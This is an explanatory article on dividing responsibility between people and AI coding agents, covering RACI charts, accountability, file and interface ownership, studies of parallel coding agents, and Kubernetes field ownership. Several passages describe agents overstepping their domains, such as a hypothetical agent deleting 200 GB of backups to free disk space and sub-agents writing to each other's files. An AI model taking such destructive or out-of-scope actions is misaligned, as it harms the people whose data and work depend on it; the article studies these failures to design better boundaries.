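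The researchers then surveyed a wider group in August and September 2026. They kept answers from 242 people and classed 171 of them as agent users, meaning they worked with coding agents at least monthly and named at least one they used. Respondents rated who should do each of 19 tasks, on a five-point scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The blog posts had been clear enough for Ververs and colleagues to predict the answers for 15 tasks. Agent users' answers confirmed 11 of these predictions, contradicted two and left two unclear.

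The two contradicted cases were judging which information matters for a task and splitting work into pieces small enough for a person to review. Both tasks had belonged to the human in 2025 and were now shared. Ververs and colleagues attribute the changes to agents getting better at managing context and planning.

However, "shared" describes an average. For splitting up work, 43% of users leaned towards the agent, 27% leaned towards the human, and only 30% chose "about equally". Some of the apparent joint work is therefore disagreement about who should do the job. The comparison over time also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because it compares four experts with a different, much broader group. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn and do not treat the sample as representative.

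Views on the final decision shifted far less. When asked who should judge whether a change is ready to ship, 86% of users leaned towards the human and 6% towards the agent. Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for the agent's mistakes.

In the survey, about a third of users preferred to work closely with the agent, instead of dividing the work cleanly, on a familiar change that is easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task where mistakes would be hard to spot. Finally, the researchers analysed 154 written answers about the ideal way to work with an agent, using a coding agent to apply concepts that a researcher had defined or approved. Most respondents distinguished between steps for the human, steps for the agent and steps to do together. One common pattern was to agree on the problem together, let the agent build the solution alone and then review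 it.

This suggests giving each phase its own row in a responsibility chart. For example, "Replace the backup program" would need different letters for choosing the new program, installing it and approving the switch.

### Whether an agent can be accountable

Some published charts give software an A. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) describes a system of agents that lets a bank's staff and customers question and adjust a program that decides on short-term loans. Its RACI table gives the system the R for an individual loan decision and a business manager the A, but gives the system both letters for creating work tickets. The AAM/5C chart also gives a software role both letters, for detecting deadlocks between agents.

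These internal chores can matter. If HADA fails to create a ticket for a customer's complaint, the chart makes no person accountable for the failure. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta call the table illustrative, and their five scripted scenarios tested the system rather than the choice of letters. One scenario happens to show how an empty cell can hide a problem. A data scientist adds applicants' ZIP codes to the loan program, and nobody notices the ethical problem until a customer complains. In the table, the manager for values and ethics has an empty cell for optimising the program and only an I for approving its release.

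*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, which is the obligation to do a task, from backward-looking responsibility, which links a party's behaviour to a failure that has already happened. Backward-looking responsibility depends on what the party knew, intended and was able to do. An agent with the R for test restores has forward-looking responsibility for them. If the company later loses its data, people will ask who bears backward-looking responsibility for the loss.

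A RACI chart shows who is accountable for a failure, but not what caused it. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts methods that assign responsibility by role, such as RACI, with methods that look at who caused the damage and could have foreseen it. If the agent deletes the folder that the backup timer writes to, the administrator is still accountable and has to explain the loss, even though the agent caused it. Someone has to read the logs to find out how it happened.

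Cranefield and Oren describe accountability as a relationship in which one party can demand an account from another. The second party provides information, the two discuss it, and the first reaches a judgement, possibly with a penalty or a remedy. To take part, an agent would have to plan for possible questions, keep suitable records, explain itself and change its behaviour afterwards.

They illustrate this with an invented earthquake rescue. A robot delivers supplies hours late because of an obstacle missing from its map. When the operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey, it answers that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones maintenance so that the drones can survey more often. A few days later several drones stop working, and this time the operator has to account for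 the failure. The operator had not consulted a maintenance technician, so a new rule requires it, which in RACI terms adds a missing C (consulted).

An agent on the server could do much of this. With good logs, it could explain why a test restore failed, and the administrator could correct its instructions. But it couldn't compensate the company for lost data. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it may have to answer for. They report no experiment, and it is unclear whether a language model would respond to the prospect of a penalty that way.

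An agent may still do better work when it alone holds a duty. In the sepsis experiment, a single safety lead with extra authority and a written specification closed the safety gap, while shared responsibility did not. This partly supports giving one agent a clear forward-looking duty, but it doesn't show that the agent could answer for a failure.

Most of the literature assigns the accountable role to people. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) lets an organisation record that an agent carried out a change, but requires a person or institution with the formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. It notes that current rules place legal duties on people and organisations, and leaves open whether future law might treat AI systems differently.

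Naming someone in the A column can also be unfair to them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns that employees used as "liability buffers" for badly designed systems are left "formally responsible but practically powerless". This already happens to some extent in finance, where *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that an AI system made the important decision and workers had to explain it to customers. One developer in the survey by Ververs and colleagues feared a job in which "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

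Smith and Erwin's rule that authority must accompany accountability is a good test. The administrator should have the A on the small server as long as they can refuse a change, can see what the agent did and have time to look. If the agent makes 200 changes a night and nobody can review them, the company should limit what the agent may change before making anyone accountable for the result.

### When the chart does not match the work

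One objection to RACI charts is that they record formal roles, which may differ from who actually makes the decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives an invented example in which company policy requires a regional director to approve discounts above 10%. The director is new, and sales teams still take difficult cases to the predecessor, whom they trust. The pricing system may also still list the predecessor as the approver. An agent set up from that system would block the new director and have no record of the informal arrangement. Shariff thinks human staff have always made up for such mismatches by using judgement, which agents cannot do because nobody has written the informal arrangements down.

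Shariff proposes measuring the gap between documented and actual authority by comparing decision logs, patterns of meetings and messages, and interviews. Nobody has tested the measure yet, and Shariff's pilot study is only planned. But the problem is familiar enough to take seriously without a tested measure. For example, the web developer may always have chosen the database version on the small server, even if the chart assigns that decision to someone else.

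But drawing up a chart can expose this kind of gap. Smith and Erwin distinguish between what people think their job is, what others expect of them and what they actually do, and they use the chart to make a group discuss the differences. They also send the draft to everyone on it who missed the meeting. The administrator could compare the chart with the last ten database changes, see that the web developer decided all of them, and give the developer the A or at least a C. This benefit is lost if the administrator writes the chart alone and hands it to the agent, which has no way to detect inaccurate rows.

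Another objection is that charts go out of date and are too coarse for work that changes hands within minutes. Smith and Erwin expect "drift" in how people see their roles and advise against charting a process that will soon change. NMSU IT PMO lists failing to update the chart as a common mistake. Agents make this worse because a new model may be able to take over tasks the old one could not. Ververs and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep redefining their role relative to the agent.

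It helps to chart only recurring work. Someone will still need to answer for the nightly backup next year, even if a different agent tests the copies. Naming roles instead of people also helps, because the chart stays valid when staff change. The company can also review the chart whenever it adds a timer, changes the agent's model or finds a duplicate job. None of this helps when the administrator and the agent pass one repair back and forth during an outage. They need a quicker way to show who is working on what, such as a temporary claim. The chart can only establish who has the final say if they disagree.

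### Evidence that charts improve results

Few studies have measured whether RACI charts improve results. *Creating effective academic research teams* reports comments from two teams that used one. Project managers said the chart helped them balance the workload, reassured the leadership that most or all areas had someone covering them, and showed new members who did what. These comments are encouraging, but the paper did not compare the teams with others that had no chart.

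Cedstrand, Augustsson and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a co-created occupational health intervention on stress*, ran a stronger study of a related measure. They followed two regions of a Swedish construction company for two years, one of which worked on clarifying duties and on structured site rounds. In their main analysis, they found no difference between the regions in any outcome, including stress. Role clarity showed signs of improvement among professionals, the group for whom the company clarified duties. But the researchers could not assign the regions at random, the pandemic disrupted the work, and the company's own rating of how well it clarified duties rose only from 3.55 to 4 out of 5. The study is also weak evidence about charts in particular.

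In health care, *Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice* links unclear roles to duplicated and missed tasks. That supports the aim of a RACI chart, though a team could also clarify roles by talking. None of these three studies involved AI agents. To find out whether a chart helps on its own server, a company could count duplicate jobs, missed test restores and unanswered questions for a few months before and after introducing one.

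## Where to draw the line between one domain and the next

Naming an owner for a domain helps only if everyone can tell where the domain ends. A RACI chart, for example, can assign the nightly backup to the administrator without defining what the backup includes. Suppose the agent on the small company's server is responsible for keeping the disk from filling up, and it finds 200 GB of old backup files and deletes them. The chart is compatible with both the agent's view that the files were wasted disk space and the administrator's view that they were backups.

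### Files, functions, resources and decisions

File boundaries are the easiest to check, because anyone can see which files a change touched. *CodeTeam* (2026), a system in which several agents write a program together, assigns each source file to one agent. But a list of who owns each file doesn't specify what other agents may do with it. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) therefore proposes four roles for files in a task: editable, inspect-only (the agent may read but should not change them), required (the task should involve them, even if the request doesn't mention them) and protected. The backup settings could be inspect-only for the agent, which needs to know when the backup runs but has no reason to change the settings.

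A domain can also be as narrow as a single function, a named piece of a program that other pieces can use. In *VERDICT* (2026), where agents check that code meets its specification, each function's contract has one agent as its owner. The contract states what the function guarantees to the code that uses it. Other agents can read the contract and ask its owner for changes. Without a single owner, several agents could revise the same contract in inconsistent ways.

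A boundary can also follow a resource, such as a disk or folder, or a type of decision, such as how long to keep old backups. The administrator who owns "backups" would own something different under each choice.

| Boundary | What the administrator would own | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File | The backup timer and its settings file | Whether the agent may start another backup job in a new file |
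| Function | The part of the backup script that copies the database | Everything outside the script |
| Resource | The backup folder | Whether the agent may fill the rest of the disk |
| Decision | What to back up, when, and how long to keep it | Which files the agent has to leave alone |

Dividing domains by decision fits the purpose of a domain best, but an agent can't tell from a file's name which decisions depend on it. It makes sense for each entry to list both the decisions and the parts of the system they cover: "The administrator decides what to back up and how long to keep it. This covers the backup timer, its settings and everything in the backup folder." With that entry, the agent would have known to ask before deleting the 200 GB.

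### Planning around declared scopes

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats boundaries between coding agents as a scheduling problem, to solve before anyone starts work. Each work item *w* has a declared scope σ(*w*), the set of files it will write, and a set *c*(*w*) of interfaces it consumes. An interface is whatever one part of a system lets other parts rely on, such as the location of a file or the name of a data field. Two relations follow:

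- Items *v* and *w* conflict if their scopes intersect: σ(*v*) ∩ σ(*w*) ≠ ∅.
- Item *w* depends on item *v* if *w* consumes something that *v* produces: σ(*v*) ∩ *c*(*w*) ≠ ∅.

A plan sorts the items into batches so that no two items in a batch write the same file. It also sets the order for merging the finished changes into one version, with producers before consumers.

Take three changes to the server's backups, listed in this order.

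| Work item | Writes | Consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the backup to a new folder | Backup settings | – |
| Write a restore test | Test script | Backup settings |
| Add the website's images to the backup | Backup settings | – |

The planner would proceed as follows:

1. It links producers to consumers. The restore test relies on the backup settings, which both other items change, so it depends on both.
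2. It gives each file to the first item on the list that writes it. The folder move gets the backup settings and the restore test gets its own script.
3. It marks the items that can't go ahead as originally written. These are the image item, which writes a file that belongs to the folder move, and the restore test, which relies on settings that are about to change.
4. It sets the merge order. The folder move and the image item depend on nothing, so they go first, in the order of the list, followed by the restore test. If items depended on each other in a circle, the planner would break it by dropping a link from the producer with the fewest consumers.
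5. It forms batches by going through the items in merge order and putting each in the first batch where it shares no file with another item. The folder move goes into batch one. The image item clashes with it and goes into batch two. The restore test writes only its own script, so it joins batch one.

One agent can therefore write the restore test while another moves the folder, even though the test merges last. This works only if the agent writing the test learns about the new folder in advance.

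If the scopes are accurate and no dependencies are circular, two agents never write the same file at once and no consumer merges before its producer. Muku acknowledges that this is nearly a tautology. Researchers need to test whether agents keep to their scopes and whether anyone can state the scopes correctly beforehand.

### What happened when agents had a plan

Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares three conditions: no coordination, a warning once another agent's change touches a relevant file, and the planner. It began with nine simulated scenarios, with scripted edits but real merges.

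| Result over nine scenarios | No coordination | Warning | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that merged cleanly and passed a final check | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Merge conflicts | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Lines of wasted code | 54 | 49 | 0 |

Warnings worked as well as the planner when changes were made one after another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after the edit and made no difference. These figures are weak evidence about real agents, because a scripted agent made the right edit whenever the planner had marked its item.

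The live experiment is more informative. One agent renamed a field in a company's invoices from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents. Another agent, working in a separate copy of the code, wrote a function to add up invoices. They changed different files, which merged without a conflict. The table shows how often the combined program also worked. The 95% intervals show how uncertain the planner's success rate is after so few runs.

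| Model | Runs per condition | No coordination | Warning | Planner | 95% interval for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 23–88% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 57–100% |

Without the planner, a stronger model didn't help, because the second agent's copy of the code didn't contain the new field name. Agents that received the warning knew only that a teammate might be editing a file, and they still used the old field.

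The planner's instructions described the new field exactly, arrived before the work started and came with a merge order. Because the experiment changed all of these at once, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from scheduling and how much from telling the agent about the field. Muku has not yet tested a detailed warning that arrives late.

Muku tested whether agents running on Opus 4.8 would stay out of a file that another agent owned when told to. All five did, and each put its new work in a separate file. This is encouraging, but with only five agents, the true rate of straying could be up to about 43% by the same interval method. The boundary was also a single file, which is about as clear as a boundary can be.

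A further experiment tested whether decisions carry over to later sessions. A program had two interchangeable login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. Agents in a new session always chose the wrong module without a record of the decision, and always chose the right one when they had a record from an earlier session. Each of the two models tested, Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5, had five runs. The reason for the old database version on the small server would need a similar record.

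### Scopes that nobody could have listed

Muku wrote all the scopes by hand, and inferring them from a description of a task remains unsolved. Even careful people get them wrong. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that removes an outdated option from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. After one agent changes the central code, three others update separate parts of the framework. Two of the three write to the same test file, so one of them never runs its intended test setup, but the tests still pass. One agent's code also reads a value that the central change deleted. The plan did not list this dependency because only a rarely used debugging feature needs the value.

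Mraz and colleagues say that two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. Muku's model also covers reads, but only those that somebody has declared in advance. An agent discovers what it needs to read as it works, so Mraz and colleagues propose recording everything it sees through its tools.

They also tested the Django task, where running the subtasks in parallel, in the planned order, took about 40% less time than running them one by one but produced errors. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the subtasks one by one. An administrator could treat boundaries the same way, starting with a reasonable division and correcting it whenever something breaks. An agent that finds halfway through a task that it needs another party's file can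 claim the file temporarily.

### Why changes that merge cleanly can still fail

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a textual conflict, the merging tool can't combine two edits. In a build conflict, the edits merge but the result doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the merged program builds but behaves wrongly. A clean merge therefore rules out only textual conflicts.

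In the currency case, the agents had separate areas of ownership and respected them. The owner of the invoice file was entitled to rename a field, and the owner of the totals was entitled to read it. But nobody was responsible for making sure both agents used the same name and unit for the field. Their work was interdependent, which is one of the criteria for a joint activity, but this was hard to see because they worked in separate files.

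Two changes can clash even if neither alters an existing interface. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which stores copies of prices to make lookups faster, and makes the existing update function clear the old copy. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. When this function lowers a cached price from 100 to 80, the combined program still returns 100. The cache introduced a rule that every price update must clear the stored copy, and the second agent had no way to know about it.

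Xia and colleagues also measured such failures on tasks they constructed around 12 real pieces of Django code. While an agent wrote code that used one of these pieces, a script changed that piece. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes each worked alone but failed when combined. A short message describing the change fixed 89 of 108 runs without assigned scopes. This suggests much of the planner's benefit in the currency experiment could have come from the information it passed on. However, the message was complete and accurate, and real agents may not write such good ones while they are still working.

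These failures may be much rarer in practice. When Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes that Django had already accepted, only one of 834 runs showed such a failure. They think review had probably made the changes compatible before Django accepted them. An agent that changes a live server without review doesn't have that protection.

### Dividing by file or by how closely parts belong together

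If interfaces between domains cause trouble, it makes sense to draw the lines where there are few of them. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, present Co-Coder, which divides a program's files among agents by cohesion, meaning how strongly the files in a group depend on each other compared with files outside it. It looks for the division *P* with the lowest total cost:

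*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + α · *C*(*P*)

*W*(*P*) is the time taken by the longest chain of sequential work. *C*(*P*) is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and α sets how much they count relative to time. Adding agents usually shortens the chain but creates more dependencies between different agents' files.

Co-Coder starts with a language model's outline of what each file contains and which other files it uses. Files that many others rely on each form their own group, so that they don't hold up other work. Files that pull many others together go into one group, which integrates the program. An algorithm called Infomap then groups the remaining files by modeling a random walk along the dependencies and finding sets of files that the walk rarely leaves. Finally, Co-Coder splits off files that an agent could write independently, if this saves more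 time than the extra coordination takes. Agents start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 18 Python projects from the CodeProjectEval benchmark, with three runs per project and GPT-5 mini throughout.

| Division of work | Tests passed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 20.1% | 46 minutes | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 minutes | $1.65 |
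| Claude Code's agent teams, which divide the work themselves | 16.3% | 11 minutes | $0.38 |
| Groups by cohesion | 34.1% | 22 minutes | $0.67 |

Agents assigned one file each often produced interfaces that didn't match, then spent money on repairs that achieved little. On ten smaller projects, a single agent passed 56.8% of tests, one agent per file passed 57.7%, and agents assigned files grouped by cohesion passed 68.1%. The advantage of grouping over a single agent tended to be larger in projects with more dependencies per file.

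But Co-Coder's agents also waited for the files they depended on, which the agents with one file each did not do, so some of the gain probably came from better timing instead of better boundaries. If nearly every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work.

Dividing the server by cohesion would mean giving the backup timer, its settings and the restore test to the same party, even though they are three separate files. The list of scheduled jobs is more like one of Co-Coder's widely used files. Backups, updates and clean-up all rely on it, so it should probably have its own owner.

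### Overlaps and gaps among sub-agents

Many coding agents can now decide how to divide a task and start sub-agents to do the parts. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without sub-agents allowed, for 2,124 runs in total. They read the records of all 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents and found 804 coordination failures. The ones below are most relevant to boundaries.

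| Failure | Instances | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write to the same or related files without coordinating | 213 | 26.5% |
| Agents disturb a shared environment, such as a temporary folder | 54 | 6.7% |
| Nobody owns a required part of the work | 16 | 2.0% |
| Agents build related parts without agreeing on an interface | 5 | 0.6% |

Most of the other failures involved timing and workload, such as sub-agents running out of time before they finished. Clearer boundaries would not have prevented those failures.

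Overlaps were far more common than gaps, but a gap can ruin the whole result. In one Kimi Code run, five sub-agents were assigned utilities, documentation and other parts of a program, but none got the core module. The program passed none of its tests.

Dividing ownership by file would not have prevented some overlaps. Two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests, and one kept testing without noticing that it was now using the other's data. The folder wasn't part of the program they were building, so only dividing ownership by resource would have prevented the conflict.

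Disagreements over interfaces were rare in this count, which weakens the case for treating them as the main danger. The main agent could sometimes repair them. For example, one sub-agent represented file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the two formats.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, describe a more serious case, in which agents rebuilt the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed. Of these, 69 needed two of the libraries to reach the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided a way to do so. No agent owned the connection between the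 ten parts, although each part had an owner. Each setup was run only once, so the result shows how such a gap arises but not how often.

A clean division of work can also work well. In a task that Li and colleagues describe, the main agent wrote the core of a text-extraction program while eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks. Together they took 468 seconds, compared with 734 for one agent working alone, and both versions passed every test.

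### Running systems, where effects cross boundaries

Coding agents can work on separate copies and find out at the merge whether their changes fit together, but on a running system each change takes effect immediately. Janz and colleagues examine this problem in their June 2026 Internet-Draft on agents that manage networks. These agents overlap in what they watch, what they control and what they would change. Boundaries matter most for agents that act, because an agent that only observes and reports can cause a conflict only through the agents it informs.

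The clash between an agent's goal and a manual setting, such as the old database version, is one of their five types of conflict. The other four could also occur on the small server.

| Type of conflict | Example on the server | Remedy in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One party must keep 30 backups and another must keep the disk half empty, which leaves room for only ten | Refuse one demand or set a priority |
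| Soft contradiction | More frequent backups slow down the website | Find a balance or negotiate |
| Action and ordering | The agent deletes old logs before or after the backup copies them | Fix the order |
| Impact | The agent compresses large files on one disk, and the website slows down | Rehearse the change, or check its effects afterwards |

Reading everyone's instructions is usually enough to find a hard contradiction, but it may not reveal an impact conflict, which can occur even if each agent stays within its own domain.

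In one example, a mobile network gives more capacity to a slice, the share of the network reserved for a particular service. Four automated functions respond, each correctly. The radio function takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second. The function that reroutes traffic takes seconds to minutes to catch up, while a third is already letting more users in and a fourth is still modifying the slice. Until all four have finished, the neighbouring slice is too slow for its users. Nobody could have found the problem by checking the four requests individually, because it comes from their timing.

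Janz and colleagues recommend first trying such changes on a simulated copy of the network, and being able to return to the last working configuration. For tangled parts of a system, they recommend encapsulation: putting everything that interacts closely inside one boundary, managing it centrally and presenting a simple interface to everything outside. They would place a network agent inside such a domain instead of letting it act as an independent peer that changes the same equipment.

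This resembles Co-Coder's grouping by cohesion, although the draft reports no experiment. On the server, backups, updates and restarts affect each other through their timing, so one party could schedule all three and tell everyone else only that the server may restart between 4 and 5 a.m.

### Declaring the interfaces as well

One reply to the currency case is that the declaration was incomplete. Whoever owns the invoice file could also own its interface, and declare which fields others may rely on and what those fields mean. *CodeTeam* does this by specifying, before any agent starts writing code, which functions each file provides to the others.

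An agreed interface also helps with repairs. In one experiment in *The Specification Gap* (2026), an agent had to combine two other agents' incompatible versions of a program for recording students' results, one storing the students as a list and the other as a lookup table. The combined program passed 30 of 31 tests when the agent had the full specification, but only two when it had just a report of where the versions conflicted. A report that two parts disagree doesn't show which one is right. This was a single task, but the result is consistent with the failure of vague warnings in NP-Bench.

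*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has software enforce the interfaces. Each part of a program has one owner, which records what the part will offer to others. The software creates placeholders from this record so other agents can write code that uses the part before it exists. When the owner submits the finished code, the software checks it against the record and rejects it if the two clearly differ. If the owner changes the interface, any agent registered as relying on it can't finish until it has read the new version.

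These teams passed an average of 52% of tests across five models and three benchmarks, compared with 47% for a single agent and about 41% for teams that exchanged ordinary messages. They also used 46% more tokens (units of text) than a single agent. The system also lets agents share findings, so the difference in test scores doesn't come from declared interfaces alone. In one set of runs, the software caught at least one broken interface in 54% of tasks. The agents often broke interfaces they had declared themselves, which suggests that writing them down isn't enough.

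The software checks names, types and similar features of the code, but these don't capture everything other parts rely on. If the invoice field had changed from dollars to cents but was still a number named "amount", the check would probably have missed the change. It would probably also have missed the rule that every price update must clear the cache. An owner has to state such things in words, and the parties that rely on them should supply tests.

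The owner's tests are often too narrow. Lyu and colleagues found 15 cases in which agents working in teams broke existing features by editing code that all input passed through. In 14 of them, the agent ran tests after the edit, but none of those tests used the kind of input that no longer worked.

For the server's backups, an interface could be as short as "a complete copy is in the backup folder by 3 a.m., and the administrator announces any change of folder a week ahead". The agent's monthly restore test can rely on that without knowing how the backup works. If the administrator moves the folder without announcing it, the next test will fail, which may be up to a month later.

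## How Kubernetes records which program owns an object or a field

The restore test on the small server reveals an unannounced change only after it has been made. Kubernetes, the system for running software across many machines, can reject some conflicting changes before they take effect because it stores the name of whoever manages a setting with the setting.

Kubernetes represents everything it runs as objects, and most objects contain a desired state, such as "three copies of the website". A controller is a program that repeatedly compares the actual state with the desired state and corrects the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room to the temperature somebody set. If a machine running one copy of the website fails, a controller has another copy started. Kubernetes has many small controllers, each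 for one aspect of the system. Controllers, people and people's tools all read and change objects through a central program called the API server.

Kubernetes objects include pods, which each run one copy of a program; ReplicaSets, which each keep a set number of identical pods running; and Deployments, which manage ReplicaSets. People usually edit the Deployment and leave the ReplicaSets and pods to the controllers.

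### How two controllers undo each other's work

Two controllers that set the same field to different values can keep overwriting each other forever, even if neither is faulty, because they never stop checking. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 would run against each other in the same way if they shared a room. A person who found the same setting reversed for the third time would probably ask who was changing it.

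Strimzi, a program that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, got into such a loop with Kyverno, a tool that applies an organisation's policies to everything in the system. According to Strimzi's *Kubernetes Server Side Apply*, a proposal for fixing the problem, the loop went like this:

1. Kyverno added an annotation, a short note attached to an object, to every object in the system, including Strimzi's.
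2. Strimzi compared its object with the version it had built, found an annotation that did not belong there, and removed it.
3. The removal counted as a change to the object, which triggered Kyverno's policy, and Kyverno added the annotation again.
4. Strimzi removed it again, and so on.

Strimzi did not use the annotation, but it treated everything on the object as its own, so it treated any addition as an error. It already had a fixed list of additions to ignore, and its developers considered letting users extend the list. They decided against it because Kubernetes had a feature designed for the purpose, server-side apply, which records who manages each field of an object.

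The agent and the administrator of the small server were in the same loop, only a slower one, over the database version.

### One managing controller for each object

Kubernetes first dealt with such fights at the level of whole objects. A ReplicaSet finds its pods with a selector, a condition on their labels such as "every pod labelled *tier: frontend*". Suppose two ReplicaSets have the same selector, but one has a target of three pods and the other five. When there are five pods, the first deletes two. The second then finds only three and starts two more. In *ControllerRef proposal*, a design document last edited in 2017, the Kubernetes developers gmarek and enisoc warn that such fights can destabilize the API server and leave operations hanging.

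Kubernetes records an object's owner in an owner reference, which is stored inside the object. Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* distinguishes owner references from labels, which sort objects into groups. Owner references help the parts of Kubernetes avoid interfering with objects they don't control. *ReplicaSet* shows the owner reference for a pod that belongs to a ReplicaSet called "frontend", and *OwnerReference* defines the reference's fields.

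| Field | Value for this pod | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| apiVersion | apps/v1 | The version of the interface that defines the owner |
| kind | ReplicaSet | The owner's type |
| name | frontend | The owner's name |
| uid | e129deca-… | A unique identifier, which tells the owner apart from a later object with the same name |
| controller | true | Whether this owner is the managing controller |
| blockOwnerDeletion | true | Whether this pod can hold up the deletion of its owner |

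An object can have several owners, but only one of them can be its managing controller. The API server rejects any change that would add a second managing controller. This resembles the rule in RACI charts that each activity has exactly one accountable party, except that software enforces the Kubernetes rule.

gmarek and enisoc add three rules for controllers, which they call the "Three Laws of Controllers":

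1. **Take ownership.** A controller marks every object it creates as its own. It may also adopt an object that has no managing controller.
2. **Don't interfere.** It does not edit, scale or delete an object it does not own, except to adopt it under the first rule.
3. **Don't share.** It does not count another controller's objects towards its own target.

Under these rules, the two ReplicaSets stop interfering with each other and settle at eight pods, three for one and five for the other. That may be more than anybody intended, and gmarek and enisoc still regard overlapping selectors as a user error.

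They also chose to store the reference in the object and not just in the controller's memory, so that a crash would not change which controller owned which objects. They preferred the reference to an older annotation that recorded which controller had created an object, because the creator may no longer be in charge. Similarly, a comment naming the person who set up a timer on the small server in 2019 doesn't show who looks after it now.

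### Adopting, releasing and deleting objects

In Kubernetes, an orphan is an object without a managing controller. A ReplicaSet that finds an orphaned pod matching its selector adopts the pod by adding an owner reference to it. If two controllers try to adopt the same pod, the API server accepts the first reference and rejects the second.

An example from the Kubernetes documentation shows how crude this matching is. The "frontend" ReplicaSet has a target of three pods. Someone creates two pods by hand that run a different program but have the label *tier: frontend*. If the ReplicaSet already has its three pods, it adopts the two new ones and immediately terminates them as surplus. If the handmade pods existed before the ReplicaSet, it adopts them and starts only one of its own, so two of the three "frontend" pods run the wrong program.

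The design proposal lets each type of controller set its own conditions for adoption. For example, a StatefulSet, which runs programs whose copies have fixed identities, only adopts pods whose names fit its naming pattern. A controller that is being deleted must not adopt anything.

A ReplicaSet releases a pod if someone changes the pod's label so that it no longer matches the ReplicaSet's selector. The ReplicaSet removes its owner reference from the pod and starts a replacement. The Kubernetes documentation describes this as a way to take a pod out of service for debugging or data recovery without the controller interfering.

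When somebody deletes an owner, Kubernetes also has to do something about its dependents, the objects that list it as their owner. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes three options:

- In background deletion, the default, Kubernetes deletes the owner at once and cleans up the dependents afterwards.
- In foreground deletion, it keeps the owner visible until it has deleted the dependents whose references block the owner's deletion.
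- With orphaning, it deletes the owner and leaves the dependents running.

A new ReplicaSet with the same selector can then adopt the orphans, though it won't change them to match a new template. This lets someone replace a controller without interrupting the Pods' work.

### Recording a manager for each field

Strimzi and Kyverno both wrote to the same object for good reasons, so allowing only one managing controller per object would not have helped. They needed a way to divide ownership within the object, which server-side apply provides.

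In the older method, client-side apply, people describe the desired state in a file called a manifest and submit it with kubectl, the standard command-line tool. Kubectl compares the new manifest with the last one it applied and with the live object, then sends the changes. It keeps no record of other tools' changes, so it can overwrite them without warning. Kubernetes' *KEP-555* (2018), the proposal for server-side apply, lists this among the problems to fix: "Alice applies something, then Bob applies something: surprise!" Server-side apply moved the comparison to the API server, which receives all changes, and became a stable feature in 2021.

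In Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, each party sends only the fields it needs to set, together with its name as a field manager. A field manager is a named party that Kubernetes records as managing a field. Suppose party *p* sends a request, and for any field, let *x* be its current value and *M* the set of managers already on record. The rules amount to the following.

| What *p* does with the field | Who is in *M* | Result |
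|---|---|---|
| Sends a new value | Nobody except perhaps *p* | The value changes, and *p* is the only manager |
| Sends a new value | Someone other than *p* | Conflict: the server rejects the whole request |
| Sends a new value with force | Someone other than *p* | The value changes, and *p* replaces all the other managers |
| Sends the same value *x* | Anyone | The value stays, and *p* joins *M* |
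| Omits a field it used to apply | *p* and others | The value stays, and *p* leaves *M* |
| Omits a field it used to apply | Only *p* | The server deletes the field or resets it to its default |
| Omits a field it never managed | Anyone | Nothing changes |

With these rules, Strimzi can leave Kyverno's annotation out of its request, and the annotation stays where it is.

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) tests the rules on a Deployment with three replicas, or copies, that someone had applied with kubectl. When a second manager called "helm" applies five replicas, the server refuses and reports a conflict with "kubectl" over the replica count. The second manager can then force the change, drop the field from its manifest, or accept the current value and become a joint manager. If it becomes a joint manager, neither manager can later change the value without a conflict.

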